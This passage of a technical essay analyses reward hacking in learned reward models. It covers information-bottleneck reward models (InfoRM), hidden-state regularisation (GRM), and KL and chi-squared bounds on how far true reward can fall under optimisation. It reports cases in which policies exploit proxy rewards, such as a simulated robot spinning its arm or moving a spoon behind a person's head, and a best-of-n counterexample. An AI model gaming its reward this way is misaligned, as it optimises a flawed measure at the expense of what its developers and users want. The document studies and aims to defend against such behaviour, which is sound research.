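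This bound has its own gap when the decoder also learns from the training set. An encoder fixed in advance carries no information about the coin tosses, but a decoder trained on its output can still memorise the labels. Sefidgaran and colleagues point out this kind of dependence between encoder and decoder, which is why their bound swaps representations only between examples with the same label.

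### Compression with and without better predictions

The odometry experiments show that a bottleneck can improve predictions while removing information. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct the input features from the representation. The reconstruction error was 0.039 without a bottleneck, 0.044 with one and 0.054 when the network was given pure noise, so the bottleneck discarded some of the information in the input. The bottleneck also reduced the error in estimated movement on new driving sequences from 6.6 to 6.1 centimetres.

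Stronger compression did not keep helping, however. These are errors on new sequences for a version that also used motion sensors:

| Bottleneck weight | Driving: position (cm) | Driving: rotation (degrees) | Drone: position (cm) | Drone: rotation (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.39 | 0.048 | 2.78 | 0.081 |
| 0.01 | 5.59 | 0.045 | 2.77 | 0.079 |
| 0.1 | 5.80 | 0.042 | 2.76 | 0.074 |
| 1 | 6.48 | 0.038 | 8.73 | 0.095 |

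On the driving data, the heaviest compression gave the best estimates of rotation but worse estimates of position than no bottleneck. On the drone data, it tripled the position error. These are errors on new data rather than generalisation gaps, so heavy compression may have hurt by removing useful information, which would harm a reward model as much as overfitting.

Lyu and colleagues cite several studies that question whether compression causes better generalisation in practice. InfoRM's results are consistent with that doubt, because it was hardly more accurate than the ordinary reward model on new comparisons like those in its training data. It improved more clearly on other kinds of data and in reinforcement learning, where none of these bounds applies.

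### New responses from a different distribution

All the bounds assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. Suppose a bound did guarantee that a reward model misranks at most 2% of comparisons from that distribution. The model could still misrank every comparison involving a rare type of response, as long as those comparisons made up at most 2% of the total. Reinforcement learning could then make that type of response common, and the guarantee would not limit the resulting error rate.

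Zhang and colleagues trained their method on simulated driving in clear weather and tested it in rain and fog. The bottleneck reduced the rotation error by 18% and the position error by 1%. But the weather changes independently of the network's mistakes, whereas reinforcement learning trains the policy to produce more of the responses that the reward model overrates.

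## Which spurious features compression removes and which it keeps

A bottleneck would still help in reinforcement learning if it removed the features that lead a reward model to overrate responses. Achille and Soatto (2017) prove in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* that compression removes nuisances, meaning features independent of the label. But length and flattery usually predict the label, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that compression removes them.

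### The nuisance theorem

Let N be a nuisance, so that I(N;Y) = 0. Suppose that S keeps all the information about the label that the input contains, I(S;Y) = I(X;Y), and that N can affect S only through X. Then

I(S;N) ≤ I(X;S) − I(X;Y)

The proof has three steps:

1. S depends on the label and the nuisance only through X, so the data processing inequality gives I(S;Y,N) ≤ I(X;S).
2. The chain rule splits the left side into I(S;N) + I(S;Y|N).
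3. N is independent of Y, so knowing N does not make the label less uncertain by itself, but it may help S to predict the label. Therefore I(S;Y|N) ≥ I(S;Y).

Together these give I(S;N) ≤ I(X;S) − I(S;Y), which is the theorem, since I(S;Y) = I(X;Y).

The last inequality holds even if S has lost some information about the label. Its right side equals I(X;S|Y), the quantity that InfoRM's objective penalises. If that quantity is 2 bits, S contains at most 2 bits of information about any nuisance. This bound is better theoretical support for InfoRM than the generalisation theorem in its appendix.

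In the eight comparisons from the first section, length carries 0.189 bits about the label, so it is not a nuisance and the theorem does not cover it. Whether the longer answer is also the more detailed one is a nuisance, because the two coincide three times in four whichever answer the annotator prefers. A representation of both detail and length contains 0.811 bits about this nuisance, which is the theorem's limit of 1.811 − 1. A representation of detail alone contains no information about the nuisance but 0.189 bits about length, so removing every nuisance does not make a representation independent of length.

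Achille and Soatto also show that some nuisance comes within H(Y|X) of the limit. If the input determines the label, the gap is zero. In that case, a representation that keeps all label information is free of nuisances exactly when it is as small as possible. They consider the gap negligible in most applications, which is reasonable for photographs of handwritten digits. But if random errors flip a quarter of preference labels, H(Y|X) is at least 0.811 bits, so the gap may not be negligible.

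### Noise, redundant correlates and predictive correlates

Write Q for the quality people want and F for some other feature of a response. What an ideal bottleneck does with F depends on what F adds to Q:

| Type of feature | I(F;Y) | I(F;Y given Q) | Example | Ideal bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0 | 0 | A random reference number in the text | Discards it |
| Redundant correlate | above 0 | 0 | Length, if annotators judge only detail | Discards it |
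| Predictive correlate | above 0 | above 0 | Length, if annotators also like length itself | Keeps it if it predicts well enough |

Compared with storing Q and F, storing only Q loses I(F;Y|Q) bits about the label and saves H(F|Q) bits of storage. It gives a better objective whenever

I(F;Y|Q) < β · H(F|Q)

For noise and redundant correlates, the left side is zero, so dropping F is worthwhile at any positive β unless Q already determines F. For predictive correlates, the result depends on how strongly F predicts the label. If the longer of two equally good answers wins 60% of the time, a bottleneck with β = 0.1 discards length, as it discarded accuracy in the earlier example, but it keeps length if the longer answer wins 75% of the time.

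Some features predict the label only in combination. Suppose half of all prompts ask for a brief answer, and annotators prefer the shorter answer to those prompts and the longer answer to the rest. Neither length nor whether the prompt asks for brevity predicts the label alone, so both are nuisances by Achille and Soatto's definition, but together they determine it. A bottleneck can discard each of them as long as it keeps the information about which answer better fits the request.

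InfoRM's shorter responses would make sense if length was redundant or only weakly predictive of preferences in its training data. To find out which, one could ask experts to pick out pairs of equally good answers and check how often the original annotators preferred the longer one.

Another InfoRM result doesn't fit the theory of ideal bottlenecks. In CausalRM's sycophancy test, a stock phrase began 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones. If its appearances in the two responses of a pair are independent, the phrase carries 0.46 bits about the label. It takes about 1.6 bits to store, so an ideal bottleneck with β = 0.1 would keep it. Yet the phrase harmed InfoRM much less than it harmed an ordinary reward model. Some other effect of InfoRM's design, such as the noise in its representation, may have helped.

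### A good short answer and a bad long one

Suppose that half of all responses are good, half are long, and the two properties are independent. Annotators rate one response at a time, and Y records whether they approve. These are the approval rates:

| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 60% |
| Bad | 60% | 10% |

Length is a predictive correlate here because it adds 0.15 bits of information about approval to the 0.12 bits that quality alone provides. Padding a bad short answer raises its approval rate as much as making it good would.

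A representation can group the four types of response in several ways:

| S distinguishes | I(X;S) | I(S;Y) |
|---|---|---|
| All four types | 2 | 0.273 |
| Good long, bad short, and the other two as one group | 1.5 | 0.273 |
| Good from bad | 1 | 0.120 |
| Long from short | 1 | 0.120 |
| Bad short from everything else | 0.811 | 0.215 |

Merging good short answers with bad long ones removes half a bit from the representation and loses no information about approval, because annotators approve of both equally often. The merged representation therefore scores better than the full one on the bottleneck objective at any positive β. It contains 0.5 bits about quality and 0.5 bits about length, so compression has not favoured quality over length.

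An ordinary reward model that fits these labels perfectly also gives the two types the same score. The tie comes from the annotators' ratings here, not from compression in the evaluator, which is how Wang and colleagues explain such ties. But the bottleneck makes the tie harder to undo. With the full representation, a developer who knows that length should not count can average over long and short answers, which gives 75% for good answers and 35% for bad ones. With the merged representation, nothing computed from S can separate a good short answer from a bad long one. With DIR, the developer would avoid the problem by naming length as a bias. Length and quality are independent here, so removing length would remove no information about quality.

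Heavier compression does not help, because once β exceeds about 0.085, the best fixed grouping of the four types separates bad short answers from all the others, leaving bad long answers grouped with the good ones. This grouping contains more information about approval than a representation of quality alone and takes less storage, so representing only quality is not the best choice at any β.

A small change to the example shows why noisy labels weaken the nuisance theorem. If the two middle approval rates were 50% instead of 60%, annotators would approve half of the responses in which quality and length match (good long and bad short) and half of those in which they don't. Whether quality and length match would therefore be a nuisance. But any representation that keeps all the information about approval has to separate the 90%, 50% and 10% groups, so even the smallest one fully reveals this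 nuisance, which is one bit of information.

### Combining compression with invariance

Labels from a single group of annotators cannot show that favouring length is a mistake, but labels from several groups might. Suppose a second group likes brevity and approves of 60% of good long answers, 90% of good short ones, 10% of bad long ones and 60% of bad short ones. Both groups approve of 75% of good answers and 35% of bad ones, so quality predicts approval in the same way for both, while length predicts it in opposite directions.

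In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) study methods that use such differences. They call each source of data an environment. A feature is invariant if its relationship with the label is the same in every environment, and spurious if the relationship changes. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), an existing method, searches for a representation on which the same final layer is optimal in every training environment. In the example, a representation of quality alone meets this requirement, but one of length does not.

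If the two groups supply equal numbers of labels, the effects of length cancel, and a bottleneck trained on the pooled data would discard length. If three quarters of the labels come from the first group, the pooled approval rate for good answers is 82.5% when they are long and 67.5% when they are short. Length then still predicts approval, and excluding it requires knowing which group each label came from. If every group likes length, knowing the group does not help either, because length is then an invariant feature, although developers would still call it spurious.

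Ahuja and colleagues find that compression helps when the invariant features are fully informative, meaning that nothing else in the input adds information about the label. The eight comparisons are a case of their simplest example. Let the difference in score between the two answers be a·D + b·L, where D and L are +1 or −1. The preferred answer leads by a + b when it is the longer one and by a − b when it is not. In place of an exact bottleneck, Ahuja and colleagues penalise the variance of the output, which here equals the average squared lead. Each comparison then contributes

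loss(lead) + γ · lead²

where γ is the weight of the penalty. This sum has a single minimum, so one size of lead is best for every comparison. Both a + b and a − b can equal it only if b is zero, so the penalty removes length completely.

In ordinary training, a larger lead always lowers the loss, so no lead is best, and length's relative influence fades only slowly. For a spurious feature that agrees with the true one 90% of the time, Ahuja and colleagues prove that the ratio of the spurious weight to the true weight is still at least 0.09 under ordinary training when training with the penalty has brought it below 0.001.

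A small remaining weight matters if the spurious feature can later take more extreme values than it did in training. A reward model that gives length a tenth of the weight of detail ranks all eight comparisons correctly, but it fails if a policy makes an answer long enough. The main theorem covers this situation for linear classifiers. It guarantees that adding an entropy penalty on the output to ordinary training removes the spurious features, under these conditions:

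- The label depends on which side of a boundary the invariant features lie, apart from random flips at a constant rate below one half.
- The training data leave a gap around that boundary and include every value the invariant features will take later.
- The spurious features are a linear function of the invariant ones plus independent, bounded noise.
- The classifier reaches the lowest possible error rate.

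Ordinary training and IRM can both fail under these conditions if the spurious features move outside their training range. The requirement on the invariant features is necessary. If there is a gap between the two classes, several boundaries fit the data equally well, and Ahuja and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the right choice once new examples fall in the gap. A policy that writes new kinds of responses could easily produce such examples.

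When the invariant features are only partially informative about the label, a bottleneck alone can keep a spurious feature instead. In one of their examples, two invariant features together determine the label except for random errors in 25% of cases, and a spurious feature copies the label with errors in 10%. The spurious feature carries 0.53 bits about the label, and the invariant features carry 0.19. Storing the invariant features alongside the spurious one takes another 0.88 bits but adds only 0.07 bits about the label, so a bottleneck with β = 0.1 keeps only the spurious feature.

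For this case, Ahuja and colleagues prove that IRM succeeds in linear regression with or without a bottleneck, but a bottleneck without IRM fails. The proof requires more than twice as many environments as the input has dimensions, so a vector of 128 entries needs over 256 and one of 4,096 needs over 8,192. Both are far more than the number of annotator groups a preference dataset is likely to identify.

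Their experiments mostly follow the theory. The table gives error rates in percent on two artificial classification tasks:

| Invariant features | Environments | Ordinary | Bottleneck | IRM | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully informative | 3 | 42 | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Fully informative | 6 | 37 | 2 | 46 | 43 |
| Partially informative | 3 | 48 | 49 | 48 | 48 |
| Partially informative | 6 | 33 | 26 | 14 | 19 |

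The main exception is the combined method, which should have succeeded in the second row but did not. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that better tuning would help it in cases like this.

"Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization" suggests that most datasets labelled by people have fully informative invariant features, because someone who labels a photograph of a cow looks at the animal and not at the grass. The paper makes an exception for blurred photographs, where the labeller may use the background as a clue. Preference data probably contain many similarly unclear cases, since an annotator who cannot check a proof in two minutes may well take its length and confident tone as signs of quality.

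### Attacks on bottleneck models

A trained bottleneck may not remove a correlate even when it is redundant. The best-known tests come from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier fail. Fischer hypothesised that compression improves robustness because a compressed representation gives each feature only as much influence as its value for predicting the label justifies, so an attacker would have to change a weak feature a great deal to fool the classifier.

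Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, concluded that earlier studies had overestimated how well these models resist adversarial attacks. Many attacks follow the gradient of the classifier's loss to find a damaging change to the input. If the loss surface is flat or jagged, the attack can fail even though damaging changes exist, a problem called gradient obfuscation.

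On images of handwritten digits, an attack that may change every pixel by half of its range can turn any image solid grey, so no classifier should identify more than about one digit in ten. Some bottleneck models did better, which means the attack had missed changes that would have worked. When Korshunova and colleagues used a stronger attack with many random starting points, accuracy fell to zero, even with a smaller limit on the changes.

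On small colour photographs, a stronger combination of attacks reduced ordinary classifiers to zero accuracy. Results for Fischer's type of bottleneck varied widely with the random seed. The best model was 15.8% accurate under these attacks, compared with over 90% on unaltered images. Korshunova and colleagues call their experiments inconclusive on whether bottlenecks help.

They also built a simple test of a redundant correlate. The sign of one number, between −10 and 10, determines the label. A second number, between −1 and 1, has the same sign 90% of the time. An ideal bottleneck would use only the first, but the trained bottleneck classifier also used the second, so small changes to the second number could make it misclassify. Korshunova and colleagues do not know why. The first number can be arbitrarily close to zero, so there is no gap between the classes, which violates a condition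 of the theorem by Ahuja and colleagues. A smooth network's predictions are uncertain near zero, where the second number helps predict the label.

A later paper, *IB-RAR* (2023), reports that adding a bottleneck penalty to adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked examples, makes classifiers more robust. It also reports some benefit from the penalty without adversarial training. Korshunova and colleagues recommend that researchers check for gradient obfuscation in any such study.

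Like these attacks, training a policy searches for inputs that the reward model scores too highly, although the policy writes text instead of altering pixels and usually has no access to the reward model's gradients. In both cases, a weak search can make a model look safer than it is. For InfoRM's simulations with a gold reward model, longer training and several runs with different random seeds would correspond to the stronger attacks.

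### Accurate reward models with the wrong features

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, carried out an early systematic study of spurious features in learned rewards. They trained small, ordinary neural networks on 52,326 comparisons of simulated robot movements, with labels generated from a known true reward. Robots then learned to maximise either the learned reward or the true one. The figures are percentages:

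| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6 | 10.0 | 82.7 |
| Feeding a person | 97.6 | 60.3 | 99.0 |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8 | 1.3 | 97.0 |

In all three tasks, the robot trained on the learned reward scored higher on that reward than the robot trained on the true reward, so weak optimisation did not cause the failures.

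In the reaching task, speed correlated slightly with the true reward in the training data, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. Removing speed and other irrelevant inputs greatly improved the result. Compression might have helped too, because the network could observe both quantities that determine the reward, the distance to the target and the effort of the movement.

The feeding task is harder for a bottleneck. The reward model should have penalised the distance between the spoon and the mouth, but it learned to use the signed difference in position, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In nearly all the training examples the spoon approached from the front, where the two measures agree. A bottleneck does not favour either of two features that are equivalent on the training data. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help, since the position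 of the spoon is relevant. Examples with the spoon behind the head would have distinguished the two measures.

Another experiment suggests that a bottleneck can do harm by removing too much. Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward model in the feeding task, although the labels still depended on it. The robot's success rate was 4.0%, against 97.3% when the reward model could observe everything relevant. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. The learned reward put too much weight on the relevant features that remained and picked up irrelevant ones. The layer that computes the score has the same problem when a bottleneck discards a weakly predictive but important feature, such as accuracy.

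Noisy labels made the learned rewards worse, often with little effect on test accuracy. In some cases, a reward model with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons produced worse robot behavior than one with 98.5%. These robot tasks had a few dozen inputs at most, so the numbers do not apply to chatbots. However, Fein and colleagues found biases in recent reward models, which shows that reward models can still rely on spurious features despite good benchmark accuracy.

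### Preserving information instead of removing it

If excess information were the main cause of reward hacking, preserving more of it should make matters worse. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, found the opposite. The layer that computes a reward model's score starts with random weights, and training it can distort what the rest of the network learned from ordinary text. The Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) therefore keeps the language model's original output layer as well and trains both layers on the same internal vector:

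loss = (1 − α) · preference loss + α · text-generation loss

In the simplest version, the second term rewards the model for giving the chosen response a high probability, so the vector must remain useful for predicting text as well as preferences.

The table gives accuracies in percent for reward models based on Gemma 2B. The last two columns are test sets with different kinds of prompts and responses from those in training:

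| Training comparisons | Method | Held-out data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Ordinary | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| 40,000 | Ordinary | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

Preserving the language model's old features is not enough for high accuracy. With the language model frozen and only a new scoring network trained on 400,000 comparisons, accuracy was just 63.8% on held-out data and 66.4% on HHH-Alignment.

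GRM also reduced reward hacking in simulations. Yang and colleagues trained proxy reward models on 20,000 comparisons labelled by a 7-billion-parameter gold model, then had each proxy choose the best of up to 405 responses to each prompt. With proxies based on Mistral 7B, the gold score rose to about 1.5 with GRM and 0.5 with an ordinary reward model. In reinforcement learning, both the gold and proxy scores rose with GRM, while the other methods' gold scores began to fall early as their proxy scores rose. GRM kept its advantage when 25% of the labels were flipped at random.

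These results closely resemble InfoRM's in simulations with the same number of comparisons and rate of label noise, although the models and prompts differed. They show that a reward model can resist hacking without a compressed representation. GRM's baselines did not include InfoRM, so the experiments do not show which works better.

One possible explanation is that both methods limit how much the network learns from its particular set of comparisons. The text-generation loss keeps the encoder close to what it learned from ordinary text, and InfoRM's noise and penalty discourage it from encoding the details of individual responses. Yang and colleagues instead derive their loss from a contest between the reward model and a policy trained to get high scores. However, they drop the exact link between score and policy that the derivation requires, so the derivation motivates the method but doesn't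 guarantee that it works.

A reward model could combine the two methods, because they can act on different parts of the network. GRM preserves information in the language model's final internal vector, whereas InfoRM restricts what passes from that vector to the score. The combined model would retain features that the bottleneck kept out of the score, and developers could use them if they later learned from better labels that those features mattered.

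## Whether compression limits the damage done by optimisation

Generalisation bounds do not cover the new responses that reinforcement learning makes common, so a useful guarantee has to limit how far the true reward can fall after the policy has changed.

Write r for the proxy reward, v for the true reward on the same scale, and e = r − v for the error. For any new policy,

change in average v = change in average r − change in average e

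Developers can measure the change in r. A constant error does no harm, so the guarantee depends on how much the average error can grow.

### The overoptimisation curve

In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised policies against proxy reward models and scored the results with a gold reward model. As the KL divergence from the starting policy grew, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Later experiments on this question, including the InfoRM and GRM simulations, follow the same design.

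Using this design, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found a large drop in gold score, from 16.4 for the starting policy to 9.2 after training on the proxy without any penalty. They did not train a policy on the gold model for comparison, because the gold model could also be hacked with enough optimisation.

The curve also appears without any training. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses and the one with the highest proxy reward is selected. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, built an artificial proxy that equalled the true reward except among its highest-scoring responses, where the relationship was reversed. When the reversal affected only the top 5% of responses, a more cautious selection rule achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from n ≈ 50 onwards. At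 n = 50, best-of-n picks a response from the faulty top 5% in 92% of cases.

### Why almost every proxy can be hacked

Skalse and colleagues proved that practically every proxy is hackable once policies may choose at random. Even a proxy that ranks all responses correctly can be hackable. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and proxy rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1. A policy that writes the best response 70% of the time and the worst 30% averages 0.7 on both rewards. Switching to the middle response every time raises the proxy reward to 0.8 and lowers the true reward to 0.5.

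Restricting the set of policies rarely rules out reward hacking. The theorem applies to any set that has volume in policy space, including the policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy and those within a fixed KL divergence of the reference. A tighter KL limit therefore does not make a proxy unhackable. For a finite set, such as five saved versions of a policy, a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists, but a trained reward model need not be one.

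As Skalse and colleagues stress, a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. In the example, fully maximising the proxy leads to the best response.

### How often the true reward can change direction

In a theorem, Khalaf and colleagues claim that as optimisation grows stronger, the average true reward either moves in only one direction or has exactly one turning point. They assume that the true reward is bounded and that stronger optimisation shifts probability steadily towards higher proxy scores. They intend the theorem to cover best-of-n and the policies that are optimal under a KL penalty. They call the result the inevitability of reward hacking, although it allows the true reward to improve steadily.

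The theorem is false as stated. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses between the 50th and 80th percentiles of the proxy score, 1 again above the 98th, and 0 elsewhere. Best-of-n then gives:

| n | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.45 |
| 12 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.87 |

The true reward rises, falls and rises again. Khalaf and colleagues' proof relies on a theorem by Samuel Karlin that limits how often the average of a fixed function can change sign as the distribution shifts, but they apply it to a function that changes with n.

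Karlin's theorem does support a weaker claim. If the true reward rises and then falls as the proxy percentile increases, best-of-n has at most one peak. Checking this condition requires true scores for the highest-scoring responses, which are the hardest to collect. The mistake also affects HedgeTune, the paper's method for choosing n, which looks for a point where the true reward stops changing. In the example, it could choose n = 3 and miss the much better result at n = 100.

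In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) saw a similar rise, fall and second rise in a simulation with log-normal errors and a different selection rule. They warn that the numerical calculation may not be reliable.

### A bound from the KL divergence

To limit the size of the loss, start with the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. Pick any λ above zero and let q be the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(λe) and rescaled. Writing out KL(π ‖ q) ≥ 0 gives

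λ · (average e under π) ≤ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + ln(average of exp(λe) under π_ref)

Now suppose the error is sub-Gaussian with scale σ under the reference policy. This means that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, or more exactly that, for every λ,

ln(average of exp(λ(e − mean of e))) ≤ λ²σ²/2

Subtracting the mean from the first inequality and dividing by λ then gives

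rise in average error ≤ KL/λ + λσ²/2

The right side is smallest at λ = √(2·KL)/σ, where it equals

σ · √(2·KL)

With σ = 1 and a KL divergence of 8 nats, λ is 4 and each term is 2, so the average error can rise by at most 4. These assumptions allow no tighter bound, because a normal distribution shifted by four standard deviations has a KL divergence of exactly 8 nats from the original.

The true reward therefore changes by at least the proxy's gain minus 4, so it rises by at least 1 if the proxy has risen by 5, but may fall by as much as 1 if the proxy has risen by 3. For best-of-n, the divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 nats when n is 100, so the average error rises by at most 2.7σ.

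This is a worst case. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that weakening the KL penalty can raise the true reward without limit if the true reward has no upper bound, the reward model's error is independent of it, and both have light tails. It concedes that this independence doesn't seem to hold in practice.

If proxy and true reward are jointly normal, the policies that are optimal under a KL penalty change the true reward in proportion to √KL, so the true reward never changes direction as KL grows. The curve that Gao and his co-authors found must therefore come from a departure from this simple case, such as heavy tails or errors that depend on quality in a more complicated way.

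### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The average of exp(λe) is then infinite for every positive λ, so the bound is no longer finite.

For example, let the probability that the error exceeds t be 1/t³ for t above 1. This distribution has a standard deviation of only 0.87. A policy can raise the average error by 4 if it makes errors above some threshold more common and otherwise behaves like the reference policy:

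| Threshold | New probability of exceeding it | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7% | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.27% | 0.037 |
| 10,000 | 0.027% | 0.0049 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00027% | 0.00007 |

With normal errors and σ = 1, the same rise takes 8 nats. Here, by contrast, the divergence can be arbitrarily small, because a tiny probability of an enormous error is enough to produce the rise.

If the true reward has light tails, such a policy can raise the proxy reward without limit while leaving the true reward almost unchanged. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Training might never find such policies. In the third row, for example, the reference policy writes a suitable response once in a trillion attempts.

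Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two public reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave 16,000 responses from a Llama chatbot scores that were close to normally distributed. It was unclear whether its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were heavy-tailed. A direct search for high-scoring strings found one with a score of 2.24, against an average of 0.33. A policy that wrote this string 1% of the time would incur 13 nats of KL divergence and raise its average score by only 0.02, a much smaller gain for the divergence than in the table's examples.

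This evidence is reassuring but limited. The tests measure the tails of the proxy rather than those of the error, and a sample of 16,000 would probably miss responses that occur once in a million. The search covers a wider range of strings, but it may miss the ones that matter most.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang study a different kind of optimisation, in which one keeps only the candidates with the highest proxy scores. They show how the outcome depends on the errors as the selection becomes stricter:

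| True reward | Error | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to its starting level |
| Never above 0 | Power law, with heavier tails for worse candidates | Falls without limit |

In the third row, a candidate can pass a very high threshold only with a huge error. When a power-law error exceeds a high level, it tends to do so by an amount proportional to that level. A worse candidate needs a larger error to pass, so its score tends to overshoot the threshold by more. Among the candidates that pass, those with higher proxy scores therefore tend to have lower quality.

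The last row shows why it matters whether errors are independent of quality. The errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, so the proxy looks equally accurate for good and bad candidates. Strict selection still favours the worst candidates, because their errors have the heaviest tails.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a rough rule for how strict selection can safely be. With a correlation of 0.99 between proxy and true reward, one should keep at least the top 14%, and keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule does not hold in general, since in one of their own examples, where the true reward also has a power-law tail, the harm begins at far stricter selection than the rule predicts.

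### A bound from the correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues derive a guarantee that does not need light tails. They define a proxy by its correlation ρ with the true reward under the starting policy, which must be positive. In place of the KL divergence they use the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = (average of π/π_ref under π) − 1

If one measures both gains in standard deviations under the starting policy, then

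true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)]

To derive the bound, we rescale both rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 under the starting policy, then subtract ρ times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder has mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average under the new policy is at most √((1 − ρ²) · χ²), and rearranging gives the bound. With ρ = 0.8, χ² = 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9, the true reward rises by at least 0.375 standard deviations.

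The bound requires only finite variances, so it covers the power-law example. In that example, χ² grows from about 730 in the first row of the table to about 7 million in the last, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. A chi-squared penalty would therefore strongly discourage policies that a KL penalty barely penalises.

This bound is weak because χ² grows very fast. It is always at least e^KL − 1, which is 2,980 at a KL of 8 nats. With ρ = 0.8, the proxy would then have to gain 33 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement. Even for a normally distributed proxy optimised under a KL penalty, the bound stops guaranteeing improvement at about 0.9 nats. A developer also needs some true rewards to estimate ρ.

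In their experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties on a chatbot and on several simulated control tasks. One task is to give insulin to a diabetic patient, with a proxy that puts too much weight on the price of insulin. The table gives median true rewards over five runs, and higher is better:

| Penalty | Chatbot | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, no training | 16.37 | −72.6 |
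| None | 9.16 | −599.0 |
| KL on actions | 16.81 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared on actions | 16.94 | −74.8 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | – | −47.6 |

For the chatbot, both penalties prevented hacking, and the difference between their results was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues chose each penalty's strength using the true reward, which a developer normally can't observe.

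The insulin task shows the danger of penalising only actions. Giving slightly less insulin each time changes each action only a little, but the effects add up to very unhealthy glucose levels. Only penalties that also covered the patient's condition improved on the starting policy. When a chatbot writes a single response, there are no later steps for it to affect, so the two kinds of penalty are equivalent. They would differ for a language model that takes many steps or uses tools.

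### Drift in the latent space

Each policy over responses produces a distribution over the compressed representation S, and the data processing inequality applies to divergences as well:

KL between the distributions of S ≤ KL between the policies

We call the left side latent drift and the right side response drift. The proxy depends only on S, so its average can rise by at most σ_r · √(2 · latent drift), where σ_r is the sub-Gaussian scale of the score itself. Limiting latent drift therefore limits how far the proxy's average can rise, however much the response text changes.

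A bottleneck may also make heavy-tailed scores less likely. InfoRM's penalty pulls S towards a standard normal distribution. If S followed that distribution exactly, and the score never changed by more than L when S moved by one unit, the score would be sub-Gaussian with scale L. But the penalty is an average over the training data, so a few responses could still have extreme representations.

The same difficulty prevents I(X;S) from limiting latent drift. Suppose the reference policy writes three kinds of response, and S records which kind:

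| Kind | Share | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Poor | 49.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Garbled | 1% | 2 | 0 |

I(X;S) is 0.74 nats, only 0.05 more than if garbled responses did not exist. A policy that always writes garbled text has a latent drift of ln 100 = 4.6 nats. It gets twice the score of a good answer and loses all the true reward. If garbled text were rarer, it would add even less to I(X;S), but the policy could do the same damage. A small I(X;S) under the reference policy therefore cannot guarantee a small loss from hacking without a further assumption about rare responses.

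### True reward among responses that share a representation

Limiting latent drift directly deals with the garbled responses, but the true reward can also fall when the distribution of S does not change at all. Suppose S records only whether an answer sounds confident, and the reward model gives confident answers one point. The true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In each policy below, confident and hesitant answers are equally likely to be correct:

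| Policy | Confident | Correct | Proxy reward | Latent drift (nats) | Response drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 90% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 100% | 90% | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| B | 100% | 50% | 1 | 0.69 | 1.20 |
| C | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.51 |

Policies A and B have the same scores and the same latent drift, but B gives far more wrong answers. C has no latent drift, yet it has lost as much accuracy as B. For both B and C, response drift exceeds latent drift by 0.51 nats, which measures the change among responses that share a representation.

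A guarantee based on latent drift therefore needs a further condition. Let m(s) be the average true reward of the reference policy's responses with representation s. Let δ be the average amount by which the new policy's responses fall short of m(s). The same argument as before gives

change in true reward ≥ change in proxy reward − σ · √(2 · latent drift) − δ

where σ is now the scale of the proxy's error relative to m(s). To know in advance that δ is small, one needs the true reward to vary little among all responses with the same representation, including those that only the new policy would write. Measuring the variation among the reference policy's responses is not enough.

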